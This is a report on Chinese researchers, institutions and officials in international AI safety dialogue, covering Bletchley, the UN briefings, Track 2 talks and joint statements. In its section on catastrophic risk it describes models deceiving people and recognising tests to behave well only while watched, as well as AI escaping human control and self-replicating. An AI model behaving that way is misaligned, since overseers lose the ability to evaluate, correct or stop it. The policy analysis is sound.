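# Chinese researchers and institutions in international AI safety dialogue: participation, positions and the limits of cooperation

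## The Chinese participants and the forums where they met Western counterparts

International AI safety dialogue is the loose set of meetings, joint statements and government summits in which people from different countries discuss how to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm. Chinese participation became conspicuous in 2023, when several of the country's best-known computer scientists signed warnings about AI and a Chinese vice minister attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China both lead in building powerful AI systems, and relations between them are poor. Guest, Aird and Heide argued in *International AI safety dialogues* (2023) that cooperation on safety is therefore unlikely unless somebody sets out to create it.

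A few terms recur in these discussions. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential systems. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose the ability to direct its future. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. A red line is a capability or behaviour that an AI system must never have or show, whoever builds it. One commonly proposed red line is an AI system copying itself without human approval.

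### The word anquan

Chinese documents on the subject mostly use the term AI *anquan* (安全). *Anquan* means both "safety" (no accidents) and "security" (no attacks, no threats to the state), so translators have to choose between them. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes "safety/security" in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) wherever the context leaves the meaning open.

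A technical standard from February 2024 shows how broadly the word "safety" is used. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued by TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, sets out what a company must check before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. The committee's own English title uses "security" where the American translators chose "safety".

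Most of the text concerns content. An appendix lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "socialist core values" such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the image of the state and damage to national unity. Companies should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. They should keep a second bank of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a random sample of at least 300 of them. A third bank holds questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these.

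Cybersecurity gets less space. Other laws and standards require companies to maintain it, along with data security, and TC260 added a security assessment of the hardware and software a model depends on. Only one sentence of the general provisions covers loss of control. In it, the committee told companies to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. Kwan Yee Ng noted in the talk *AI Policy in China* that no test accompanies this sentence. A company can therefore report a refusal rate and pass its anquan assessment without anyone checking whether people could stop the model if it misbehaved.

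Readers can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2024, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI anquan. They placed the clause near biosafety and disaster relief and covered AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concluded from this that they had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he could not tell which ones.

### The institutions

The table arranges the main Chinese bodies by how close they are to the state. Its entries for the ministries follow Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a guide to the agencies on both sides of the US–China talks.

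| Group | Bodies | Tie to the state | Part in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministries and regulators | Ministry of Science and Technology; Ministry of Foreign Affairs; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Organs of the government and the Party | Research policy; diplomacy; industrial policy and technical standards; control of online content and clearance of chatbots |
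| State think tanks | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT); China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | CAICT belongs to the industry ministry; Western analysts link CICIR to the Ministry of State Security | Model testing and policy reports (CAICT); foreign and security policy (CICIR) |
| State-backed laboratories | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI); Shanghai AI Laboratory | State funding or affiliation | Model development, safety research and testing |
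| Academy and university | Chinese Academy of Sciences; Tsinghua University | State institutions | Research; advice to ministries |
| Companies | Zhipu AI, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and others | Subject to CAC clearance | Development and sale of models |
| Social enterprise | Concordia AI | Outside the state | Safety research; meetings of Chinese and foreign experts |

The ministries that represent China abroad have less power over AI at home than the CAC, which Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) describes as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology sent a vice minister to Bletchley and a delegation of the same rank to the Paris summit of 2025. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs states China's principles in international talks, but according to Asia Society it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct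 the other agencies, and it relies heavily on outside experts. TC260 works under the CAC, whose head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. This probably helps to explain why political content comes first in TC260's list of risks.

Developers have to register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and submit a safety self-assessment. Ng saw this as an opportunity because, if regulators came to worry about a risk such as AI helping people make biological weapons, they could add a test for it to a procedure that companies already follow.

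BAAI has no close American equivalent. Guest and colleagues described it in 2023 as a quasi-government organisation, funded by the central government and the city of Beijing, and one of the leading developers of frontier models. In 2025 the United States added it to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations under export restrictions, which would make its presence at official talks awkward. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of China's most prolific publishers of technical safety research.

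The categories in the table overlap. The organisations that drafted TC260's standard included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, Zhipu AI and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei. The standard sets rules for what chatbots in China may say about politics, and several of the organisations that drafted it also send people to international safety meetings, where they discuss loss of control with Western scientists. In February 2025 some of these organisations, led by Tsinghua, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes.

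Concordia AI is the participant furthest from the government. Ng, who works there and contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of AI risks, calls it a Beijing-based social enterprise. Asia Society rates it as the most active connector between the Chinese and Western safety communities. Concordia AI also publishes a yearly survey of Chinese AI safety and an English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and in July 2026 it held a forum in Shanghai with Chinese and foreign speakers. Much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese safety policy comes through Concordia AI, which is careful with sources but has an interest in the dialogue continuing.

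### The people

Academics account for much of China's participation in these dialogues. Sheehan observed that senior Chinese scientists often have more influence on policy than their American peers, while company executives have less, because the government fills its advisory bodies with scholars. The dialogues repeatedly include the same five people, four of whom are at Tsinghua.

Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and of its College of AI. He spent thirty years at American universities, where his work won him the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, and returned to China in 2004. Graduates of the selective undergraduate class he founded have started some of the country's leading AI companies. His influence seems to rest more on that standing than on any office. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built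 Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) includes a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping in its profile of him, but no government advisory post.

Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yao and two Western scientists at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. The dialogues bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. He and Yao were also senior advisers to the first edition of the international scientific report on AI safety, which the British government commissioned.

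Xue Lan is a scholar of technology policy, dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College and head of its Institute for AI International Governance. Singer and colleagues call him an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He has also chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee on AI governance, which wrote a set of ethical norms for AI in 2021.

Zeng Yi, the only one of the five outside Tsinghua, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He has sat on the science ministry's governance committee since 2019, according to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, which lists his appointments. Of the five, only he was a member of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, where the legal scholar Zhang Linghan also served, and he has briefed the Security Council. The UN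 has since set up a larger, 40-member scientific panel, which includes none of the five. Its two Chinese experts are Song Haitao, of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and Wang Jian, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. She is also honorary dean of the institute that Xue heads. She no longer speaks for the ministry, but most foreign listeners will remember that she once did.

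### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 means talks between governments. Only these can commit a country to anything, and the commitments may be slight. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU agreed on a description of the risks of frontier AI, but, as Sheehan pointed out, the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone. Chinese diplomats also cannot give orders to the CAC, the economic planners, the police or the army, so their promises are most reliable when the top leadership has already secured those bodies' cooperation.

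Track 2 means talks between private experts. Guest and colleagues, drawing on the literature about diplomacy, say these experts may have close contacts in government, provided everyone understands that they are speaking in a personal capacity. The IDAIS meetings are Track 2, so when Yao signs an IDAIS statement, he commits only himself, not Tsinghua or the Chinese government. The argument for such meetings is roughly that developers in each country may neglect safety because they expect no restraint from the other side. If experts from both countries put the same worry on record, that expectation weakens somewhat, and officials who later want an agreement can call on people who already know and trust each other. Guest and colleagues also warn that outsiders may accuse the participants of dealing with an adversary, and that officials may see the meeting as unauthorised foreign policy.

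In Track 1.5 talks, officials meet with private experts, usually without speaking formally for their governments. An official can try out an idea there and take it directly back to a ministry, but nothing said in the talks binds a state. Meetings do not always keep to one track. At the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on a list of red lines among themselves, then spent the second day presenting it to senior Chinese officials and company heads.

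Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants in Track 2 dialogues to have closer government connections on average than American participants, because the Chinese state has more influence over universities and companies than the American government does. They expected this to limit what Chinese participants can say and to affect how foreigners interpret them. The Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War, had a similar imbalance. A warning about loss of control from someone like Xue Lan is not government policy, but it probably does not go far beyond what the government will tolerate, and an outsider has trouble telling how much it reflects his own views rather than the political system he works in.

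### Three disputed questions

People who follow these exchanges closely disagree about their significance, and first about whether Chinese regulators and developers act on the warnings that Chinese scientists sign. In 2024, Sheehan found mounting evidence that China shares the concern about extreme risks. Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), responded to this line of argument by saying that the state's first priority is political control. Both can cite official documents because the word *anquan* has a broad meaning.

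The sharing of safety research is also disputed, because such research can be hard to separate from work that makes models stronger. Guest and colleagues warned that even a dialogue about safety might spread insights into how to build more powerful systems. It is unclear whether rivals can share safety research without giving away such insights, and the answer may depend on the kind of safety work.

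It is unclear how much the US and Chinese governments can agree on. Mistrust is the obvious obstacle, but Asia Society also describes a more ordinary one. In both Washington and Beijing, it says, decisions are made by people who do not know how to test a frontier model, and the experts who do have little authority.

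## Chinese participation in the AI safety discussions of 2023

Chinese scientists and officials discussed the dangers of advanced AI with foreigners throughout 2023. Researchers met in Beijing in June, diplomats at the UN Security Council in July, and private experts in Geneva in July and October. Ministers and company heads met at Bletchley Park in November. Some Chinese scientists also signed open letters on AI risk and, at Ditchley Park, a joint statement with Western colleagues. Most of these people spoke only for themselves, and the Chinese government joined other governments in endorsing a text only at Bletchley.

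### The Beijing conference in June

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held its annual conference on 9 and 10 June and gave part of the programme to safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke by video link and asked Chinese researchers to contribute to work on alignment. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that spring to talk freely about the dangers of AI, also spoke by video link and warned that people might struggle to control machines more intelligent than themselves. The other Western speakers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta.

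Although nobody had to agree to anything, a state-backed laboratory chose to present these warnings to an audience of Chinese engineers. It also invited LeCun, who thinks such fears are exaggerated, so the organisers probably wanted to hold a debate rather than promote one view.

### The Security Council meeting of 18 July

Britain presided over the UN Security Council in July and called the Council's first formal meeting on AI, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting and invited two outside experts to brief members alongside UN Secretary-General António Guterres: Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, spoke later for his government.

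Zeng told the Council that he was giving his personal view. He was Britain's guest, not a member of the Chinese delegation, and was also co-director of a China-UK research centre on AI ethics, according to the news report *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks*. However, the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, published his briefing the next day, according to a note under Zeng's text, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). Its editors would hardly have published it if the authorities had disliked what he said.

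Most of the briefing dealt with existing systems. Zeng argued that generative AI processes information without understanding it, so people should not trust it as a responsible agent. He also objected to chatbots that write "I think", arguing that there is no "I" in them. He said that AI should not make life-and-death decisions and that humans should always make the final decision on nuclear weapons. He also opposed letting AI negotiate for governments, because it might exploit human failings such as deception and distrust and so create catastrophic risks.

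Zeng then told the members that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near term and the long term. The UN Security Council's verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), gives his reasons. In the near term, he said, nobody has found a way to protect people from an AI system that exploits their weaknesses, and such a system would not even know what death means. In the long term, nobody has given a superintelligent system any practical reason to protect humankind, and he thought finding a solution might take decades.

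Unlike most warnings about loss of control, the near-term argument does not require a machine to be superhuman or hostile. But Zeng did not explain how a system that manipulates people would end up killing all of them. His remarks about diplomacy and nuclear weapons suggest one possible route, a war that a machine helps to start, but he did not make the connection himself. In practical terms, he proposed only that the Council consider setting up a working group of experts to study the near-term and long-term problems together.

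Zhang Jun set out five principles for governing AI: ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness, openness, and peaceful use. He did not mention extinction, but under safety he asked countries to create warning and response mechanisms, ensure that no risk escapes human control, and evaluate AI systems throughout their life cycle. He also asked leading technology companies to avoid technologies that might have serious consequences.

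The speech's best-known phrase comes from the same passage, where Zhang said humans must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". This wording appears in AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), a copy of the speech in an archive of AI policy documents, and in the report by the state newspaper China Daily (2023). However, Zhang spoke in Chinese, and the UN's translators wrote "pause button". A pause is a weaker demand than a stop, so the phrase is poor evidence that China wanted a power to shut systems down for good. Zhang did not explain in either version who would control the button or what would count as a critical moment.

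Zhang was more specific about access to technology, complaining that "a certain developed country" was building exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technological development to keep its dominance. The UN's translators also softened this phrase, to "certain developed countries". Zhang almost certainly meant the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China the previous autumn. The South China Morning Post's *China hits out at 'a certain country'* led with this complaint rather than his remark about the button. The American representative spoke next and said, also without naming a country, that no member state should use AI to censor or repress people.

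The Chinese government linked safety to demands for equal access to AI and for each country's right to regulate according to its own conditions. Other members went further on extreme risk. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that governments should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI threatened human existence. Zhang supported a central role for the UN and the search for guiding principles, but did not propose a treaty in this speech.

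The meeting was a briefing, and the members took on no obligations. Brazil's delegate doubted that the Council was the right place for the subject and preferred the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. Guterres said he was convening an advisory board on AI, which Zeng later joined. Cleverly told the members that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety in the autumn.

### The private meetings in Geneva

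Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023 without telling the public. The *Financial Times* revealed the meetings in January 2024. According to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, the companies sent scientists and policy experts, while the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state institutions. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) gives the same months and participants. Both outlets relied on the *Financial Times* report, many of whose sources were anonymous, so their agreement does not independently confirm these details.

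The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that usually works on the Middle East and North Africa, convened the Track 2 talks. The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024) reports that the group's founder, Salman Shaikh, told the *Financial Times* he wanted to bring out the vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities of AI models that people share across the globe. The talks were kept from the public, but one participant said that the organisers had briefed officials from the White House, Britain and China beforehand. All three governments were apparently content to let the talks go ahead.

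Chinese companies were largely absent. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, and Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not participate, according to DailyAI, a small news site that also drew on the *Financial Times*. People from companies that trained frontier models in North America were therefore talking to Chinese scholars and institute staff. A professor at Tsinghua could not report on Baidu's safety tests or promise to change them. This mismatch matters somewhat less than it would elsewhere because, as Sheehan observed, scholars in China often influence policy more than executives do.

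The participants described the risks of the technology and the need for more investment in safety research, and said they ultimately hoped to find a scientific way to develop more advanced AI safely. One source told the *Financial Times* that international standards on safety and alignment would be impossible without this group's agreement, and that other people would be easier to persuade once the group had agreed. The first claim seems right about the Western companies but is harder to accept about the Chinese side, since the Chinese companies that would have had to apply such standards did not take part. In *Il Sole 24 Ore*'s summary, no participant claimed that the talks had produced an agreement.

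When the *Financial Times* asked about the meetings, the Chinese embassy in London said that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance and to develop norms "based on broad consensus". Chinese officials used much the same language in public at the UN and at Bletchley that year.

### Bletchley Park: the Chinese delegation

Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit over the objections of some British politicians. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly argued that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI if it excluded a leading AI nation, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. Relations between the US and China, the two largest AI powers, worsened shortly before the summit, when the US Department of Commerce tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 17 October. A day later Xi Jinping announced the Global AI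 Governance Initiative, a statement of China's principles for governing AI.

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented the Chinese government. He could state China's position but could not make promises for its internet regulator, the CAC. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, its chief executive, Brian Tse, also attended, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent sent representatives. Two large Chinese developers were at the same summit as the heads of Western laboratories, which had not happened in Geneva.

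On the morning of 1 November Wu shared the stage at the opening plenary with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, whose department had issued the new chip rules two weeks earlier. Listeners reported his speech rather differently:

- In Concordia AI's account, Wu called for stronger management of technological risks, for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have more say in AI governance. He offered more dialogue on AI safety "with all sides".
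- In *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway*, an article for China Daily, Gale and Xing (2023) reported the offer of dialogue, the call for risk management and the request for developing countries, but not the point about human control.
- Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, noticed two other passages. Wu defended the open release of AI models, and he said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, quoted Drexel's view that the second remark alluded to the American chip restrictions.

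These accounts are compatible. Wu spoke about both safety and access to technology in one speech, as Zhang had done in July, and each listener emphasized the part that mattered to him. The remark about open release was the most relevant to the summit's subject. Anyone can run and alter an openly released model, so its developer cannot withdraw it after finding a danger. Some Western governments and experts had therefore begun to worry about misuse. Drexel pointed out that China benefits from open release.

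Little in the delegation's message was new. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that the Chinese side wanted an international mechanism "with universal participation" and a governance framework "with broad consensus". Zhang had asked the Security Council for the same things in nearly the same words, which he had taken from a Chinese government paper on global security published in February. The leadership had already approved the position Wu brought to Bletchley. That makes it a more reliable guide to Chinese policy, but it also means that the summit did not lead China to say anything it was not already saying elsewhere.

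### The Bletchley Declaration

The governments had settled the text of the Bletchley Declaration before the summit opened, as Gale and Xing noted, so the speeches on the day did not affect it. China, the United States and 26 other countries, including India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria, accepted it on 1 November, as did the EU.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) placed particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, in general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. People might misuse these models on purpose, or the models might fail to follow human intent and create unintended control problems. The countries were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This was stronger language than Zhang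 had used in July, when he spoke of significant threats and serious consequences. By joining the Declaration, the Chinese government accepted in writing that frontier models might cause a catastrophe, including by accident.

The promises that follow are mild. The countries agreed to:

- identify risks that concern all of them and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks;
- develop their own policies according to risk, and work together on these "as appropriate";
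- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
- keep up a global dialogue, with another meeting in 2024.

The countries also declared that companies developing frontier systems have a particularly strong responsibility to test them and take other safety measures. But they did not require testing, choose a body to check the results, or agree on a penalty. No country has to tell the others anything about its models. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in total in the declaration, usually qualifying a verb that might otherwise have created a commitment.

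The Bletchley Declaration does not mention extinction or existential risk, although several scientists at or near the summit were focused on these risks. It also leaves out military AI, which Zhang, Zeng and the American delegate had all raised in July, as well as open release and chip exports, on which Washington and Beijing had reason to disagree. It sets no red lines and does not include the compulsory registration of powerful models that Chinese and Western scientists had called for at Ditchley Park a few weeks earlier.

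Much of the text could appeal to Chinese officials. The countries twice allowed for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", close to what Zhang had requested at the UN. They also promised to help bridge the digital divide and to support developing countries. It is unclear whether Chinese negotiators won these passages, because India, Indonesia and Kenya also had reasons to want them. The allowance for national circumstances means that China could plausibly present its existing chatbot rules as its risk-based policy, even though those rules hardly deal with loss of control.

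### The second day at Bletchley

On Thursday 2 November the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a session for what Britain called a small group of "like-minded" senior representatives. Britain did not list China among the participants, and Wu was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph. At a news conference a journalist asked Sunak why Britain had excluded China from the final day.

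On Friday, however, Wu's ministry said that he had attended a top-level ministerial meeting on Thursday, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023). When Reuters asked why he had not appeared in public, the ministry told it to ask the British. A British spokesperson would not comment on which countries took part. Sunak had not answered the journalist's question directly, saying instead that he had achieved the outcome he wanted, with China engaged, and that those who had opposed the invitation or thought an agreement impossible were wrong.

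Neither government accused the other of lying, and both accounts may be true. Wu may have attended a different meeting of ministers, or he may have attended Sunak's session while Britain left him off the list. The public statements do not show which. On Wednesday, Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had told Bloomberg TV that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters also mentioned diplomatic protocol, since Wu was junior to the other participants, who included the American vice president and the president of the European Commission. Protocol could explain a missing handshake, but not why the British government would not say whether Wu had been there.

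The more important absence was from *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government document that came out of Thursday's session. In it, the British chair stated what the participants had agreed about testing new AI models.

| | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Statement on testing, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU |
| China | Included | Not included |
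| Companies | None named | Ten, all American or European |
| Who should test | Mainly the developers | Developers, with governments seeing that outsiders also test |
| When | Across the life of a system | Before and after release |
| Sharing of results | No provision | Governments plan to share where this is safe |
| Binding force | None | None |

Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit, but neither is among the ten companies. The ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the testing proposal. It is therefore unclear whether China refused to join or Britain did not offer it a real chance. The chair's text somewhat supports the second explanation, because it describes cooperation among governments "with aligned interests". Dowden's remark also supports it.

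Eighteen of the 28 countries in the Declaration, including China, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, are missing from the statement on testing. Most of the others were probably absent because they had no frontier developer to test. That cannot explain China's absence, because it had several large developers, two of which were at the summit.

The statement on testing was not binding either. The governments wrote that they "will plan to" collaborate and would share results where they could do so safely. But they could build on Britain's newly launched AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to test the next generation of models. Practical testing of frontier systems therefore began among American allies and their companies, without China, even though China had agreed that the risks were shared.

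### Where matters stood at the end of 2023

Observers interpreted the summit according to their expectations. A week later, Cuéllar (2023), the president of the Carnegie Endowment, called it a major diplomatic breakthrough that laid the foundations of an international safety regime. Concordia AI inferred that China wanted to engage with the world on AI. Drexel told Henshall that anyone who thought the United States and China were coming together on AI had overlooked the more important issue of the chip restrictions. He also suggested that China might be interested in safety talks because they could give it time to develop its own AI.

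The events of 2023 support Concordia AI's inference better than Cuéllar's. A Chinese vice minister came to a summit about frontier risks, though British politicians disagreed about inviting him, and his government accepted a Declaration that mentioned catastrophe. This required little of China, which did not have to open a model to foreign testers, change a domestic rule or accept an inspection. No Chinese and Western institutions had agreed to test a frontier model together, and nobody had the power to enforce the Declaration against a government or company that ignored it. A worried government and a stalling one could both have signed on these terms, so the signature alone cannot show which kind China's was.

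Two follow-up measures were more concrete. The British government told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, would lead a report on the state of the science. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were among its advisers, so Chinese scientists helped describe the risks, though they did not help test for them. Later in November, at their summit in Woodside, California, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that government experts from both countries should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The experts did not meet until the following May.

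## What Chinese experts say about catastrophic risk and a treaty

Before governments agreed on the Bletchley Declaration, several Chinese scientists asked for much more than it contained. Between March and October 2023, they joined Western colleagues in calling for a pause in training the largest models, compulsory registration, outside audits and, in one letter, an international treaty. They signed these texts as individuals, and none of the well-known Chinese scientists signed every one.

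### How people could lose control

Zeng Yi has made the case most bluntly. In a March 2024 interview, he expanded on his earlier briefing to the Security Council, saying that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might see people the way people see ants. He added that many people expect such a system to compete with humans for resources and even endanger their survival. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the interview. This memo collects only encouraging Chinese statements and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. In April 2026, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said that nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be made safe enough to avoid catastrophe, or a practical method for doing so.

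Zeng's comparison with ants is weaker than his point about missing evidence. People mostly ignore ants and harm them when they want the ground the ants live on, so the comparison works only if people would obstruct the machine's aims, which Zeng does not show. His point about evidence holds whatever the machine's aims are, because building a superintelligence is a gamble if nobody can show that it would stay under control. To rebut that point, a critic has to argue that superintelligence is far off or that somebody will find a way to control it in time.

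In June 2025 Andrew Yao warned that large models will deceive people once they become intelligent enough, and he asked for attention to "existential risks", according to a South China Morning Post report that MIRI cites. Deception matters because developers judge a model largely by how it behaves in tests. A model that could recognise a test and behave well until it ended would pass, and its developers would discover the fault only after release.

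In Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao cites several experts' view that AI may become smarter than humans, and hard to control, once it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do most intellectual work that people do. He does not oppose the technology, and says that people everywhere can live better if safety governance is done well. He recommends Shanghai as a centre for that work.

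At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, argued that AI is starting to improve itself, and that once it runs its own training it will develop faster and could go beyond what humans can predict or control. He also warned that companies and countries that rush AI into use may gain a temporary advantage while weakening human oversight. Only one slide of his talk dealt with safety, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) highlighted it because Zheng had not spoken publicly on the subject before and had briefed the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, on AI that April.

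Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan have talked more about remedies. Zhang signed a statement on extinction in May 2023, and at Ditchley Park that October he called it crucial that governments and companies invest heavily in safety research. MIRI writes that Zeng, Yao and Xue have all voiced concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI, but the only remark by Xue in its memo is about international agreements. There is better evidence of Xue's view in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an October 2023 paper in which he and 23 co-authors warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems.

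### Why one country is not enough

Their joint statements give a few reasons why no government can deal with catastrophic AI risk alone. The most familiar is competition, since a government that slows its own developers cannot be sure its rivals will do the same and may fear falling behind. At Ditchley, the scientists asked governments, "especially of leading AI nations", to rein in reckless competition.

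The Ditchley signatories asked governments to cooperate in building the ability to shut down a dangerous system and all its copies. Cooperation is necessary because a Chinese order to switch off a model has no force over a copy on a server in another country.

The signatories also called AI safety a global public good, the economists' term for something that benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. A method for keeping a model under control, for example, would protect people in every country, so each country is tempted to let others pay for the research.

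Xue, on the same panel as Sanders, said that many regional and bilateral agreements on AI exist but that they are fragmented and less effective than they should be.

All this shows that restraint by one country would not be enough, but China or the United States could still lower the risk from its own laboratories by testing their models properly, whatever the other did. The argument also does not require every country to take part. As long as most frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, an agreement between the two governments would cover most of the danger.

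### The five texts of 2023

Five texts publicly expressed these worries in 2023. Anyone could sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter in March, so Zeng, whom MIRI names as a signatory, is unlikely to be the only Chinese one. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the extinction statement in May with more than 370 signatories, including three Chinese experts by TechNode's count. CHAI, a Berkeley research centre that helped to hold the Ditchley meeting, published the meeting's full text in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

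| Text | What it asks for | Chinese signatories or co-authors | International element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | Laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; governments impose a moratorium if they do not | Zeng Yi | Addressed to all laboratories |
| Extinction statement, May | The world treats the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhan Xianyuan, at release | A "global priority", with no mechanism |
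| *Managing AI Risks*, October | A third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use; registration, incident reporting and audits; state power to license or pause development | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi | National bodies that can promote international agreements |
| Ditchley statement, October | Registration; outside audits; red lines with immediate shutdown; a third of AI research funding for safety | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang | An "international coordination process" |
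| Treaty letter, October | Limits on computing power; a joint safety laboratory; safe access to models; a compliance commission | Zeng Yi | A ratified treaty |

The extinction statement is a single sentence that anyone who thinks the danger is real can sign, whether they want a ban, a research fund or a new ministry. Zhang Ya-Qin's signature in May is therefore weak evidence of which rules he favoured.

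The Ditchley statement is far more detailed, and most of it concerns rules that each government would make for itself:

- Developers would have to register any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and models derived from it.
- Governments would monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents.
- Independent auditors would examine the security and safety of frontier models.
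- Developers would give the authorities their risk assessments, along with predictions of how a system will behave in outside tests and after release.
- During the training of the most advanced models, and again before release, developers would have to satisfy regulators that the system will not cross a red line.

The request that companies predict their models' behavior is clever because regulators can compare a forecast with the result without first agreeing on what counts as dangerous. If the two differ, the company does not understand its model well enough.

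The Chinese text is stronger than the English in two places, and the Chinese signatories did not soften any of it for readers at home. The English text says AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese text says it will. The English asks developers to demonstrate safety to the regulators' satisfaction, while the Chinese says they must do so to obtain the regulators' approval, which is closer to a licence. Both differences may simply be due to careless translation.

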